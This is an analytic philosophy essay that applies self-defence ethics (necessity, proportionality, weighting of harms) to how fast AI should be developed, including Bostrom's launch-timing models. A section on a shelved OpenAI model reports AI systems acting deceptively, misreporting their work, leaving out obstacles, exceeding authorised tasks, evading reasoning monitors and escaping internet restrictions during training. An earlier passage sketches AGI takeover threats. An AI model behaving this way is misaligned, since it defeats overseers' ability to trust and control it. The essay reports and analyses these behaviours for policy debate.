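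Gains in wealth and knowledge have to be classified by what they do for people. A thousand dollars may prevent harm by letting a poor family buy malaria drugs, or it may let a rich family buy better wine. Learning how a parasite enters blood cells may lead to a treatment, while a proof of a theorem about prime numbers may never prevent any harm, though mathematicians would value it. When an economic forecast adds all these gains together, we have to separate them rather than multiply the total by a single v.

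A critic could explain Shiffrin's examples without assuming that harms and benefits differ in kind. The islanders are already rich, so an extra $5 million may do them less good than it appears. If they were poor, the gold would do them far more good, but it would also prevent hunger and disease. The examples may therefore show only that it matters more to help people who are badly off. Oberman similarly argues that helping people in need may be extremely important, while raising the utility of well-off people by the same amount may be trivial.

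But this doesn't account for the IQ points. Suppose that one patient will fall from an IQ of 120 to 100 unless a surgeon breaks her arm, and another will rise from 100 to 120 if the surgeon breaks hers. Each ends up at 120 with a broken arm or at 100 without one, so neither is worse off than the other. Many people would still allow the surgeon to break an arm to prevent the fall but not to produce the rise.

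Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord would distrust that judgement. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), which is about enhancing intelligence and is not a reply to Shiffrin, they argue that people often favour the existing state of affairs just because it exists. They imagine a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent genetic therapy raises it by just enough to compensate. Years later the chemical disappears. If nobody does anything, people will become cleverer than they were before the contamination. Hardly anyone would want to reverse the therapy to prevent that, which suggests the original level was not special. If so, a gain from 100 to 120 is worth as much as avoiding a loss from 120 to 100, and v should be 1 for both.

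The example shows that the higher level of intelligence is valuable, but it doesn't show that someone may injure a person without her consent to produce it. Shiffrin can agree that the gain is worth as much as the avoided loss and still deny that it gives a surgeon the same permission to operate. But setting v at zero for every pure benefit would be extreme. Dropping the gold would not seem seriously wrong if the worst it could do was give someone a small bruise, and McMahan's case of the civilians shows that an ordinary economic gain can sometimes make up for a loss. The asymmetry is best read as putting v below 1 for pure benefits, and perhaps well below 1 when the people harmed are not the ones who gain.

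### When another course does as much good

A defender who chooses a less harmful option may lose one benefit but gain another that is just as valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which Attacker is trying to kill Alice, and Defender can stop him only by killing him. At the same time, Villain is trying to kill Vicky, and Defender can scare him off with a loud noise. Defender has time to save only one of the women.

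On the standard view, killing Attacker is necessary because nothing else will save Alice. Oberman (2020), in *Killing and rescuing*, argues that Defender should instead ask whether he can save a life without killing. He can save Vicky that way, so killing Attacker is unnecessary even though Alice will die otherwise. The weighing formula supports this. Each option saves one innocent life, but saving Alice also does Attacker a weighted harm of 20 if w is 0.2. Any w above zero gives the same result if the women's lives count equally.

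The encyclopedia adds a version with trolleys. One trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto a track where it would kill a workman. Another is heading for five different people, and she could turn it onto an empty track. She has time to turn only one trolley. She clearly must not kill the workman, even though nothing else will save the first five.

Oberman needs a rule for how broadly to describe the defender's aim. In *War and poverty*, he includes a detail only if it matters enough to the person acting that it could be worth going to war over. Suppose a state can fight a foreign regime to protect a million of that regime's citizens, or can protect a million other people by relieving poverty. If the state has no special tie to either group, Oberman thinks their nationality is not worth fighting over. The kind of danger they face is not worth fighting over either,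 since a rescuer who can save either 100 people from arson or 101 from a fire started by lightning should save the 101. The state's aim is therefore to protect up to a million people, and it can do that without a war.

He gives a more personal example of the same point. A stroke is about to paralyse the left side of a woman's body, and an attacker is about to inject a chemical that will paralyse the right. A rescuer can treat the stroke or kill the attacker, but can't do both. Either way, she keeps the use of one side. If she doesn't mind which, saving the right side instead of the left doesn't justify killing the attacker.

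The view allows exceptions for special ties. If Alice were Defender's daughter, he could save her, and a bodyguard could protect his client. A state may also fight for something that relieving poverty cannot provide, such as its own territory. Even so, many wars and rescues that people now accept would be wrong on this view. *War and poverty* puts the cost of saving a life through the most effective programmes at $3,000 to $4,000. *Killing and Rescuing*, the abstract of a talk, calls the real-world implications radical.

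Suppose that Defender could easily save both Alice and a hiker with a snakebite, but doesn't intend to help the hiker. Oberman holds that killing Attacker is necessary if Defender will save both people, but not if he will save only Alice. It follows that if Defender is too lazy to help the hiker, he may not save Alice either, and both die if he obeys. This implication is especially hard to accept. McMahan can avoid it because he applies necessity only when comparing different ways of achieving the same defensive aim. He could say that Defender ought to save Vicky when he must choose between her and Alice, without calling the killing of Attacker unnecessary.

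The size of a forgone benefit depends on how broadly we describe the aim. Suppose a risky research programme would cure a disease that will otherwise kill 1,000 people, and a safer programme would cure a different disease that will otherwise kill 900. Choosing the safer programme forfeits 1,000 lives if the aim is to cure the first disease, but only 100 if the aim is to save lives. The people with the first disease would understandably prefer the narrower description, but under Oberman's test we assess the choice from the standpoint of whoever is funding the research.

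### Delay and permanent loss

The milder option may only postpone a benefit. A delay cost is what people lose because a benefit arrives later, and it can be a small fraction of what they would lose if it never arrived.

Suppose a new technology would give comfortable people a pure benefit of 10 units a year for the next 50 years, a total of 500. Developing it quickly would do bystanders an extra expected harm of 100. A safer method would take five years longer. If the technology becomes obsolete on the same date in either case, the delay loses 50 units of benefit, while abandoning the technology loses all 500. If v is 0.5, the delay counts as a loss of 25 and abandonment as a loss of 250. If the harm to bystanders has a weight of 1, the developer must accept the delay but may take the faster course if the only alternative is to abandon the technology. Under a five-to-one standard for harming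 innocent people, the weighted harm rises to 500, and the developer may not take the faster course even if the only alternative is abandonment, unless v is 1.

The five-year delay could also become permanent. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the expected loss of benefit rises from 50 to 95. But if the technology would last 50 years from whenever it arrived, a delay that was certain to end would move the benefit to later years without reducing the total. Whether that was a loss would depend on whether later benefits count for less and on who was alive to enjoy them.

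The effect of a delay on people now alive matters most when the benefit is a cure. If a drug arrives five years late, patients who survive until then lose five years of treatment, and those who die waiting never receive it.

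## Applying the comparison to AI development

If more capable AI would bring such a drug five years sooner, then slower AI development causes the same loss. But faster development may endanger everyone, including people who would never need the drug. A developer or government choosing between the two is roughly like a defender choosing between more and less force.

| Role | Self-defence | AI development |
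|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The victim or a rescuer | A developer, or a government that funds or regulates one |
| Threat averted | The attack | Disease, ageing and other catastrophes |
| Harsher option | Killing the attacker | Fast, general development |
| Milder option | Disarming him or leaving | Slower, staged or narrower development |
| Who is put at risk | Mainly the attacker | Everyone, including the patients |
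| Cost of the milder option | Injury, risk or lost freedom | Benefits that come later or never |

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches the most competent people in every kind of thinking. They write that AGI might speed up economic growth, cure diseases and counteract ageing, and that other things being equal, it would be better to have these benefits earlier. But they list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. AGI with goals nobody intended could take over, or a small group could use an obedient AGI to seize power. A state might go to war to stop a rival from building AGI. A series of smaller disruptions could end in collapse, or people could gradually hand over so much to AI systems that they lost control. These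 possibilities rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.

Each safer option means giving up something different. With slower development, the main loss is time, because every benefit arrives later. In staged development, a company trains or releases a stronger model only after the previous one has passed certain tests, which adds little delay unless a test fails. Narrower development might mean building systems that design drugs but not systems that improve AI itself. That could keep many medical benefits on schedule but permanently lose others.

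In the formula, H is the risk that the faster course adds, not the total risk from AI. Supporters of speed think this added risk is smaller than it looks. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their makers and users intend, may depend on having advanced models to study, and the models might eventually do some of the research themselves. If a slowdown delayed alignment research as much as it delayed the models, later models might be no safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument but reject its conclusion, because they think a race leaves too little time for caution and for society to adapt. The two sides disagree about the size of H, so choosing a moral weight won't settle the dispute.

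H also depends on competitors. Suppose fast development by either of two companies would add as much risk as fast development by both. If one company will go ahead regardless, the other would give up benefits by slowing down without making anyone safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the case for racing with a prisoner's dilemma. Two states get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. They argue that this picture is wrong, partly because a state can influence whether its rival races. They also argue that cooperation would deliver most of the benefits at much lower risk. If they are right, the relevant milder option is a joint slowdown, which governments are better placed to arrange than any single company.

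A competitor could also make a risky project unnecessary by producing the same cure more safely. *Necessity and Other-Defence* argues that other people's less harmful options count too. If so, a company can't justify a dangerous system by citing a cure it knows another company will soon produce with a narrower system. But the argument compares only ways of reaching the same end, so it wouldn't help a company choose between curing cancer and curing dementia.

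### People who have threatened no one

Almost none of the people whom AI development puts at risk have done anything to lose their rights, so harm to them can't count for less, as harm to a liable attacker does. The developer is the one who resembles an attacker, if anyone does, because she, like the careful driver, has chosen an activity that she knows could kill people. Putting everyone else at risk needs a lesser-evil justification.

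One of McMahan's cases shows how much difference this makes. Two culpable attackers are trying to kill a woman. If she kills them, she has a 99 per cent chance of surviving but will suffer a minor harm. Her only other option would stop the attackers without hurting them and ensure that she escapes unharmed, but it would kill an innocent bystander. That option is safer for her and kills one person instead of two. McMahan still finds it clear that she must kill the attackers, because she may not kill a bystander to gain one percentage point of safety and avoid a minor harm.

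Suppose again that death is a harm of 100, and let the minor harm be 1. Killing the attackers then has a weighted harm of 42, with 40 for their deaths at w = 0.2, 1 for the added risk to the woman and 1 for the minor harm. Killing the bystander has a weighted harm of 100 times his weight, so McMahan's verdict requires that weight to be above 0.42, more than twice the attackers'. McMahan's explanation implies a much higher weight. A lesser-evil justification requires the bystander's death to be substantially less bad than the harm it prevents, and his death is about as bad for him as the woman's would be for her. She may not kill him even if she would otherwise certainly die, so his weight must be above 1. If McMahan's rough guess of five lives saved for each bystander killed is right, it is about 5.

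McMahan's bystander is certain to die, though, whereas AI development gives each person a small chance of dying. People routinely impose small risks on one another. Motorists endanger pedestrians for convenience, and few people think driving is permissible only if it saves five lives for every pedestrian killed. But most pedestrians also use cars, buses or ambulances, and society can compensate the victims and change the rules after an accident, which would be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone. The comparison with driving supports a lower weight mainly to the extent that the people AI endangers also gain from it.

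### Twenty million lives against a tenth of a percentage point

Suppose that faster development would save 20 million people whom slower development would let die, but would add 0.1 percentage points to everyone's risk of death. For 8 billion people, that is 8 million expected deaths. These numbers are invented, and they treat all deaths as equally bad. Because the benefit consists of preventing deaths, the asymmetry between harms and pure benefits does not reduce it, and v is 1. Faster development passes if

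w × 8 million ≤ 20 million

The table adds a more pessimistic estimate of the risk.

| Added risk | Expected deaths | At w = 1 | At w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | 8 million, passes | 24 million, fails |
| 2 percentage points | 160 million | 160 million, fails | 480 million, fails |

If a bystander's death counts no more than a patient's (w = 1), saving 20 million people justifies an added risk of up to 0.25 percentage points. The limit falls to about 0.08 points at w = 3 and 0.05 at w = 5. Two people who agree about the ethics can still reach opposite verdicts if one puts the added risk at 0.1 points and the other at 2. At 2 points, faster development is unjustified even at w = 1, so the dispute over w doesn't change the verdict.

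A developer who is unsure of the risk has to weight each estimate by its probability, rather than use only the one she thinks most likely. If she gives the lower estimate a 90 per cent chance of being right and the higher one a 10 per cent chance, the average added risk is 0.29 percentage points, or 23.2 million expected deaths, which is too many even at w = 1. She has to weight the benefits by their probability too. If faster development has only an even chance of saving the 20 million, the expected gain is 10 million lives, and even the lower risk is acceptable only if w is 1.25 or less.

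The phrase "8 million expected deaths" could describe 8 million separate accidents or a 0.1 per cent chance that everyone dies at once. In the second case, the developer has a 99.9 per cent chance of saving 20 million people and killing nobody. A good outcome would not show that she was right to take the risk, just as a bystander's escape from injury would not show that a defender was right to throw a grenade beside him. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. Anyone who counts those people will accept much less risk.

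### When the people at risk also gain

McMahan's bystander gets nothing in return for his death, but in the AI example the people at risk include the patients who might be saved. If the benefits were spread evenly, faster development would give each person a 0.25 per cent chance of being saved and a 0.1 per cent chance of being killed. Setting the weight w above 1 is meant to stop some people from being sacrificed for others. If everyone can expect to gain, it is hard to see who is being sacrificed, so w should be close to 1.

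But a delay costs some people much more than others. A healthy twenty-year-old may not need the drug until long after even the slower course has produced it, while a seventy-year-old with cancer may have only a year. Suppose that all the benefit goes to 400 million seriously ill people, each of whom has a 5 per cent chance of being saved. They bear 400,000 of the expected deaths, and the other 7.6 billion people bear 7.6 million and gain nothing. If w is 1 for the ill, because they are trading one risk to themselves for another, faster development passes when

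0.4 million + w × 7.6 million ≤ 20 million

where w is now the weight for everyone else. It passes if w is no more than about 2.6. When every death had the same weight, the limit was 2.5. The overlap between beneficiaries and people at risk therefore makes almost no difference if the benefits go to a small group, although it could decide the case if they were widespread. Nick Bostrom's model of when to develop advanced AI, for instance, considers how the answer varies with people's age and health.

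Even people who gain may object that nobody asked them. A surgeon may not operate on a conscious patient who refuses, however much the operation would improve the patient's chances. Shiffrin's rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm partly because the man can't be asked, but most of the people whom AI would endanger can be. However, a developer can't limit the risk to people who agree to it, and if each of 8 billion people had a veto, somebody would use it.

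The patients could reply that they never agreed to a delay, but they are asking for help, while the objectors are asking not to be endangered. A company that develops AI slowly fails to rescue the patients but doesn't make them ill. A government that bans a willing company from going faster does something closer to what Amanda did when she stopped Valerie from saving Billy. But Valerie's rescue endangered nobody else. If she had to drive through a crowd to reach him, a police officer might be right to stop her, depending on how many people she was likely to hit.

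Voting can partly substitute for individual consent. Governments license airports and power stations over the objections of some people who live nearby, but those people at least had a vote. Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so a decision by Congress would leave most of those at risk unrepresented. A majority made up of people who gain also couldn't give away the rights of the people who don't. Wide agreement, especially among those who expect to benefit little, would be a good reason to bring w closer to 1. Without it, the people who gain nothing from the risk are in much the same position as McMahan's bystander.

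Disagreement about the odds adds to the problem. A person who thinks the added risk is 2 percentage points can reasonably refuse a gamble that would be good for her if the added risk were only 0.1 points, and the developer can't show her that the lower figure is right. Waiting for better evidence is one of the staged options, and the delay has its own downsides.

### The developer's losses and the public's

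A company that slows down may lose revenue, investors, staff and its lead over competitors. These are real losses, but they can't justify much risk to other people. Philosophers who let a defender give her own interests extra weight are usually thinking of her life or limbs. Nobody thinks a motorist may run over a pedestrian to avoid losing a contract. In the formula, lost profit belongs in C at its real size, which is small compared with millions of deaths. If the money is a reward for the harm itself, like the newspaper's fee for killing Albert, it doesn't count at all.

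Companies often describe their own losses as the public's, and sometimes they are right. If a careful company falls behind and a careless one takes its place, everyone may be in more danger. That added danger belongs in the estimate of H, and counting the company's lost market position as well would count the same loss twice. Similarly, if a company loses profits that would have paid for medical research, the loss that matters to patients is the research that doesn't happen.

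Losses to patients weigh far more, but it is less clear who may accept them. Just as a defender may sacrifice more than she has to, a company's owners may give up as much of their own profit as they like for safety. They don't have the same freedom to sacrifice patients' lives. A health ministry resembles McMahan's third party, who probably can't accept two broken legs on the victim's behalf. It has a duty to its patients and can't accept greater losses for them than morality requires.

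Someone acting for others may still have to accept some sacrifices on their behalf. McMahan thinks that whoever rescues the 100 threatened civilians must accept a 99 per cent chance of success rather than kill two bystanders to make success certain. None of the 100 has agreed to this, and together they lose one expected life. If McMahan is right, a minister can't defend imposing an unacceptable risk on the public by saying that he has no authority to give up his patients' chances, because the patients had no right to be saved by imposing that risk.

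An AI company has a weaker obligation to patients than the ministry does. Unless the company has promised treatment or taken public money to provide it, patients probably have no right to demand that it develop AI, so it may accept a greater delay than the ministry could. Private companies therefore have some freedom to be more cautious than the calculation requires, but they may not be less cautious.

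### Two existing safety standards

Regulators already have to decide how much an organisation must give up to reduce a risk. British health and safety law requires employers to protect their workers and the public so far as is "reasonably practicable". Lawyers usually trace the meaning of that phrase to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about the death of a miner. The court compared the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

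"Gross disproportion" does not specify a ratio. If it meant a sacrifice more than three times the risk, the test would work like the formula with w = 3. In the example, the safer course would forfeit 20 million lives to avoid 8 million expected deaths. That sacrifice is two and a half times the risk, so the developer would have to take the safer course. If the threshold were twice the risk, she could take the faster one.

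But the sacrifice in the 1949 case was the mine owner's. It seems fair to make a business pay more for a precaution than it is strictly worth when the business profits from an activity that endangers other people. That reason doesn't apply when the burden falls on sick people who don't profit from the activity. One could consistently hold a company to a ratio of three or more for its own financial losses and to a lower ratio when patients could die, although McMahan's argument suggests that even the lower ratio should be above 1.

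American rules on research with dangerous pathogens have used a different test. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund experiments that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. One condition was that no feasible, "equally efficacious" method could answer the same question with less risk. The government issued a broader policy in 2024, and an executive order of May 2025 called for that policy to be revised or replaced. The 2017 wording is an example of how such a rule can work, but it may no longer apply.

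This condition is nearly the same as the traditional necessity requirement. A scientist must use a safer method if it is just as good, but she doesn't have to give up any scientific benefit for safety. The framework also required the benefits to society to justify the risks, which rules out very dangerous research for a trivial gain. But the two conditions together can still permit too much. Suppose a risky project would save 20 million people and cause 8 million expected deaths, while a safe one would save 19 million and cause none. The safe project isn't equally efficacious, and the risky one saves more people than it is expected to kill. Read literally, the conditions allow the risky project, although it saves only one million more people than the safe one and causes 8 million more expected deaths. Officials could refuse it only by comparing the extra benefit with the extra risk, as Lazar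 and McMahan recommend.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always report its actions accurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

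Part of the trade-off was in the model's design. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 was less "lazy" when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions. The persistence also made the model useful. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, describes GPT-6.1 as better than earlier models at writing and at completing demanding tasks from start to finish without human help.

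When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, users gave up only the difference between it and the models they already had. GPT-6 Astra had come out on 3 September, and OpenAI says it stays within its authorised scope better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol does. The company had also released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before it shelved GPT-6.1. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that GPT-6 Astra would drive a boom in economic growth and scientific discovery. Even if he is right, shelving GPT-6.1 didn't forfeit that boom, because people could still use GPT-6 Astra.

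The loss was also short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was released on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The score rose from about 57 to 62, and the average cost per task fell from $6.24 to $4.00. OpenAI says the new model also scored 9 points higher on a test of scientific work. GPT-6.1's scores are not public, but if it was no better than GPT-6.2, users went at most seven weeks without an improvement of about this size.

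OpenAI itself may have lost more than its users did. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon both scored above GPT-6 Astra on the same index, so dissatisfied customers could switch, and those who found an equally good model would lose very little. Their departure would still hurt OpenAI's shareholders. At the time, OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for business customers and, Bloomberg reports, raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

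Because so little would be lost by waiting, even a tiny reduction in risk would make the delay obligatory. Suppose, generously, that GPT-6.1 would have saved 100 lives in those weeks by speeding up research. At w = 3, OpenAI had to hold it back if releasing it would have added more than about 4 in a billion to each person's risk of death. No test can detect a risk that small, or rule it out. The same arithmetic could be used against almost any new model, including the ones OpenAI did release, so a better reason to single out GPT-6.1 is that OpenAI had evidence that it behaved worse than a model already on the market, and could expect to offer most of its benefits in a safer form before long.

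It is less certain that the replacement was safer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. For these reasons, thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. None of these results compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6.1, so they don't show how much risk the delay removed.

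For cybersecurity, OpenAI limited its release instead of delaying it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports a test using recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and the engine that runs its code. GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened the default limits on high-risk requests. It acknowledges that this hampers some legitimate research and makes the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. A small group of separately approved users can get a version that refuses less, which recovers some of the lost benefit without offering the same help to everyone.

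Shelving GPT-6.1 did little to reduce the risks of development. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, still in training and supposed to have no internet access, got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Withholding a product from release could not have prevented this. OpenAI briefly paused training for its most capable systems and, according to Bloomberg, resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. A long pause in training would reduce the risk further, but it would also delay every later model and any help those models might have given patients.

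## Medical gains lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, millions more people would die if it were delayed by even a few months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this argument in the most detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, which is roughly AI that far surpasses people at almost every kind of thinking. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

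He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease might die on the operating table. Without the operation, her risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up until the disease kills her. She could wait for a better surgeon, but she might die first.

In the paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He doesn't say what anyone should do all things considered, and he writes that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

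### Launching now or never

The simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. A person who faced that risk every year would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

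(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. At a 90 per cent risk of extinction, for example, the average person could still expect 140 years instead of 40.

The limit is higher if life after the launch is also better, and much lower if medicine adds only 20 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these figures for the highest risk at which launching still increases expected life, adjusted for quality:

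| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The risk here is of human extinction, which is different from the risk that the AI has the wrong goals. Bostrom thinks a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, in which case the tolerable chance of misalignment would be higher still.

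The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions. Bostrom wrote in reply to readers' comments that it does not show a 97 per cent risk to be "acceptable", and that saying so could be highly misleading. But the paper's abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", so readers might understandably take the numbers as advice.

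One reader pointed out that the same arithmetic would favour killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, which is more than 40. Bostrom answered that killing people might be morally different from letting technology advance, and that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on considerations the model leaves out. If killing people is worse than letting them die, the deaths a launch causes should have a weight (w) above 1, but the model gives them a weight of 1.

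A more basic limit is that the model compares launching superintelligence with never launching it, which is like comparing a defensive killing with doing nothing. This comparison can show whether a launch is proportionate, but not whether it is necessary. In the model, launching at a 50 per cent risk of extinction raises the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 700. That doesn't make the launch necessary, because people might get most of those years at a much lower risk by waiting.

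### Launching now or later

The timing models make that comparison. In the simplest of them, people go on dying at a rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, a year until the launch. Meanwhile safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Bostrom finds the launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years of life:

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

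Here t is the best delay in years, p is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people do best by launching at once.

If the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year (r is about 0.105), the formula gives a delay of 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19 per cent. About 21 per cent of the people now alive die during the wait, but 64 per cent live to see a successful launch, compared with 50 per cent if the launch happens today. Average life expectancy is 910 years instead of 700.

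So, on the same assumptions about medicine, an immediate launch easily passes the now-or-never test but fails the necessity test. The deaths during the delay are a very large loss in this example, but launching at once would, in expectation, kill more people than it saved.

Under the formula, delay stops being worthwhile when another year of waiting would lose as many people as it saves. Near the end of the 9.4-year delay, one more year would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, from 19 to 17 per cent. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them, or about 2 per cent of everyone, would have survived a launch. Very slow safety research therefore favours an early launch. If the risk is 50 per cent but falls by only a hundredth each year, a year's wait removes half a percentage point of risk, which is too little to make up for the deaths. Very fast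 research also shortens the delay, because it soon removes most of the risk. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, the best delay is 1.7 years. The best delay is longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but useful.

Two of the model's assumptions make delay look worse than it probably is. The first is an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. About 62 million people actually die each year (170,000 a day), or 0.8 per cent. The model's rate gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a constant rate of 0.8 per cent, the best delay in the example would be nearly 20 years instead of 9.4. That is too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages, so a realistic answer is presumably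 in between.

The other assumption is that a death caused by the launch counts the same as a death from disease. Weighting deaths from the launch w times as heavily multiplies p by w in the formula. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months at w = 1 but about 11 years at w = 3. Bostrom can reply that w should stay close to 1, because in his scenario everyone at risk also stands to gain.

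### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then changes what counts as a good outcome, beginning with time discounting, which gives a year of life less weight the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the 1,400 years people could expect after a successful launch count for only about 33, and the 40 they can already expect count for about 18. Because the longer life is then worth less than twice the shorter one, the highest tolerable risk in the now-or-never model falls from 97 to 44 per cent. Discounting therefore makes it worth waiting longer, since most of the centuries that a launch could add barely count.

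He next supposes that each year of life after a successful launch is twice as good as a year now, so people lose more by waiting. If the difference in quality is large enough, discounting now favours an earlier launch rather than a later one, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

But a better future can shorten the delay only so far. Even if life after the launch would be infinitely good, with a discount rate of 3 per cent and a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, it would be best to wait about three and a half years. However large the benefit is, people have to survive the launch to enjoy it, and waiting improves their chances. This is the clearest case in which the two tests give different answers, because a large enough benefit can make almost any risk proportionate but can't make a risk necessary if a short delay would reduce it.

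The last of these changes gives extra years less value as a life gets longer. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom uses a curve from studies of how people value length of life, in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. Without discounting, a life 35 times as long would then be worth about 14 times as much. This change makes people more cautious and again moves the best launch date later.

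The table gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for several starting points. Each column keeps the changes made in the columns to its left.

| Risk today and yearly fall | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | With life twice as good | With diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
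| 50%, falling by 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80%, falling by 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom's main finding is that most of these delays are under 15 years. The results in the third row, where safety research is slow, vary much more. They range from launching now to waiting 29 years, depending on choices about discounting and quality that have nothing to do with AI. The models are therefore of little use in this case unless people already agree on those choices.

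### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, superintelligence is ready to launch and safety research proceeds at a steady rate. Bostrom then drops both assumptions. He divides the time before launch into the years before anyone has built a system capable of superintelligence and a deliberate pause after someone has. In the first period, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once the capable system exists, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with the research, so he expects rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that.

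This makes the timing of a pause matter as much as its length. In some of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls by 5 per cent a year before the system exists and at a yearly rate of 70 per cent just afterwards. Three months of waiting at the faster rate reduce the risk as much as nearly six years at the slower one. Bostrom sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For many combinations of risk and progress, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years once the system is ready. In some of these cases, it is also worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach the period of faster risk reduction sooner.

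The advice depends on two things that nobody has observed: a burst of safety progress, and a pause by whichever developer reaches the harbour first. The burst is plausible, but Bostrom assumes it rather than estimating it from data. Without the pause, going faster early on only brings the danger forward, and a company that has raced to the harbour probably has rivals close behind it. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, partly because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he also writes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months.

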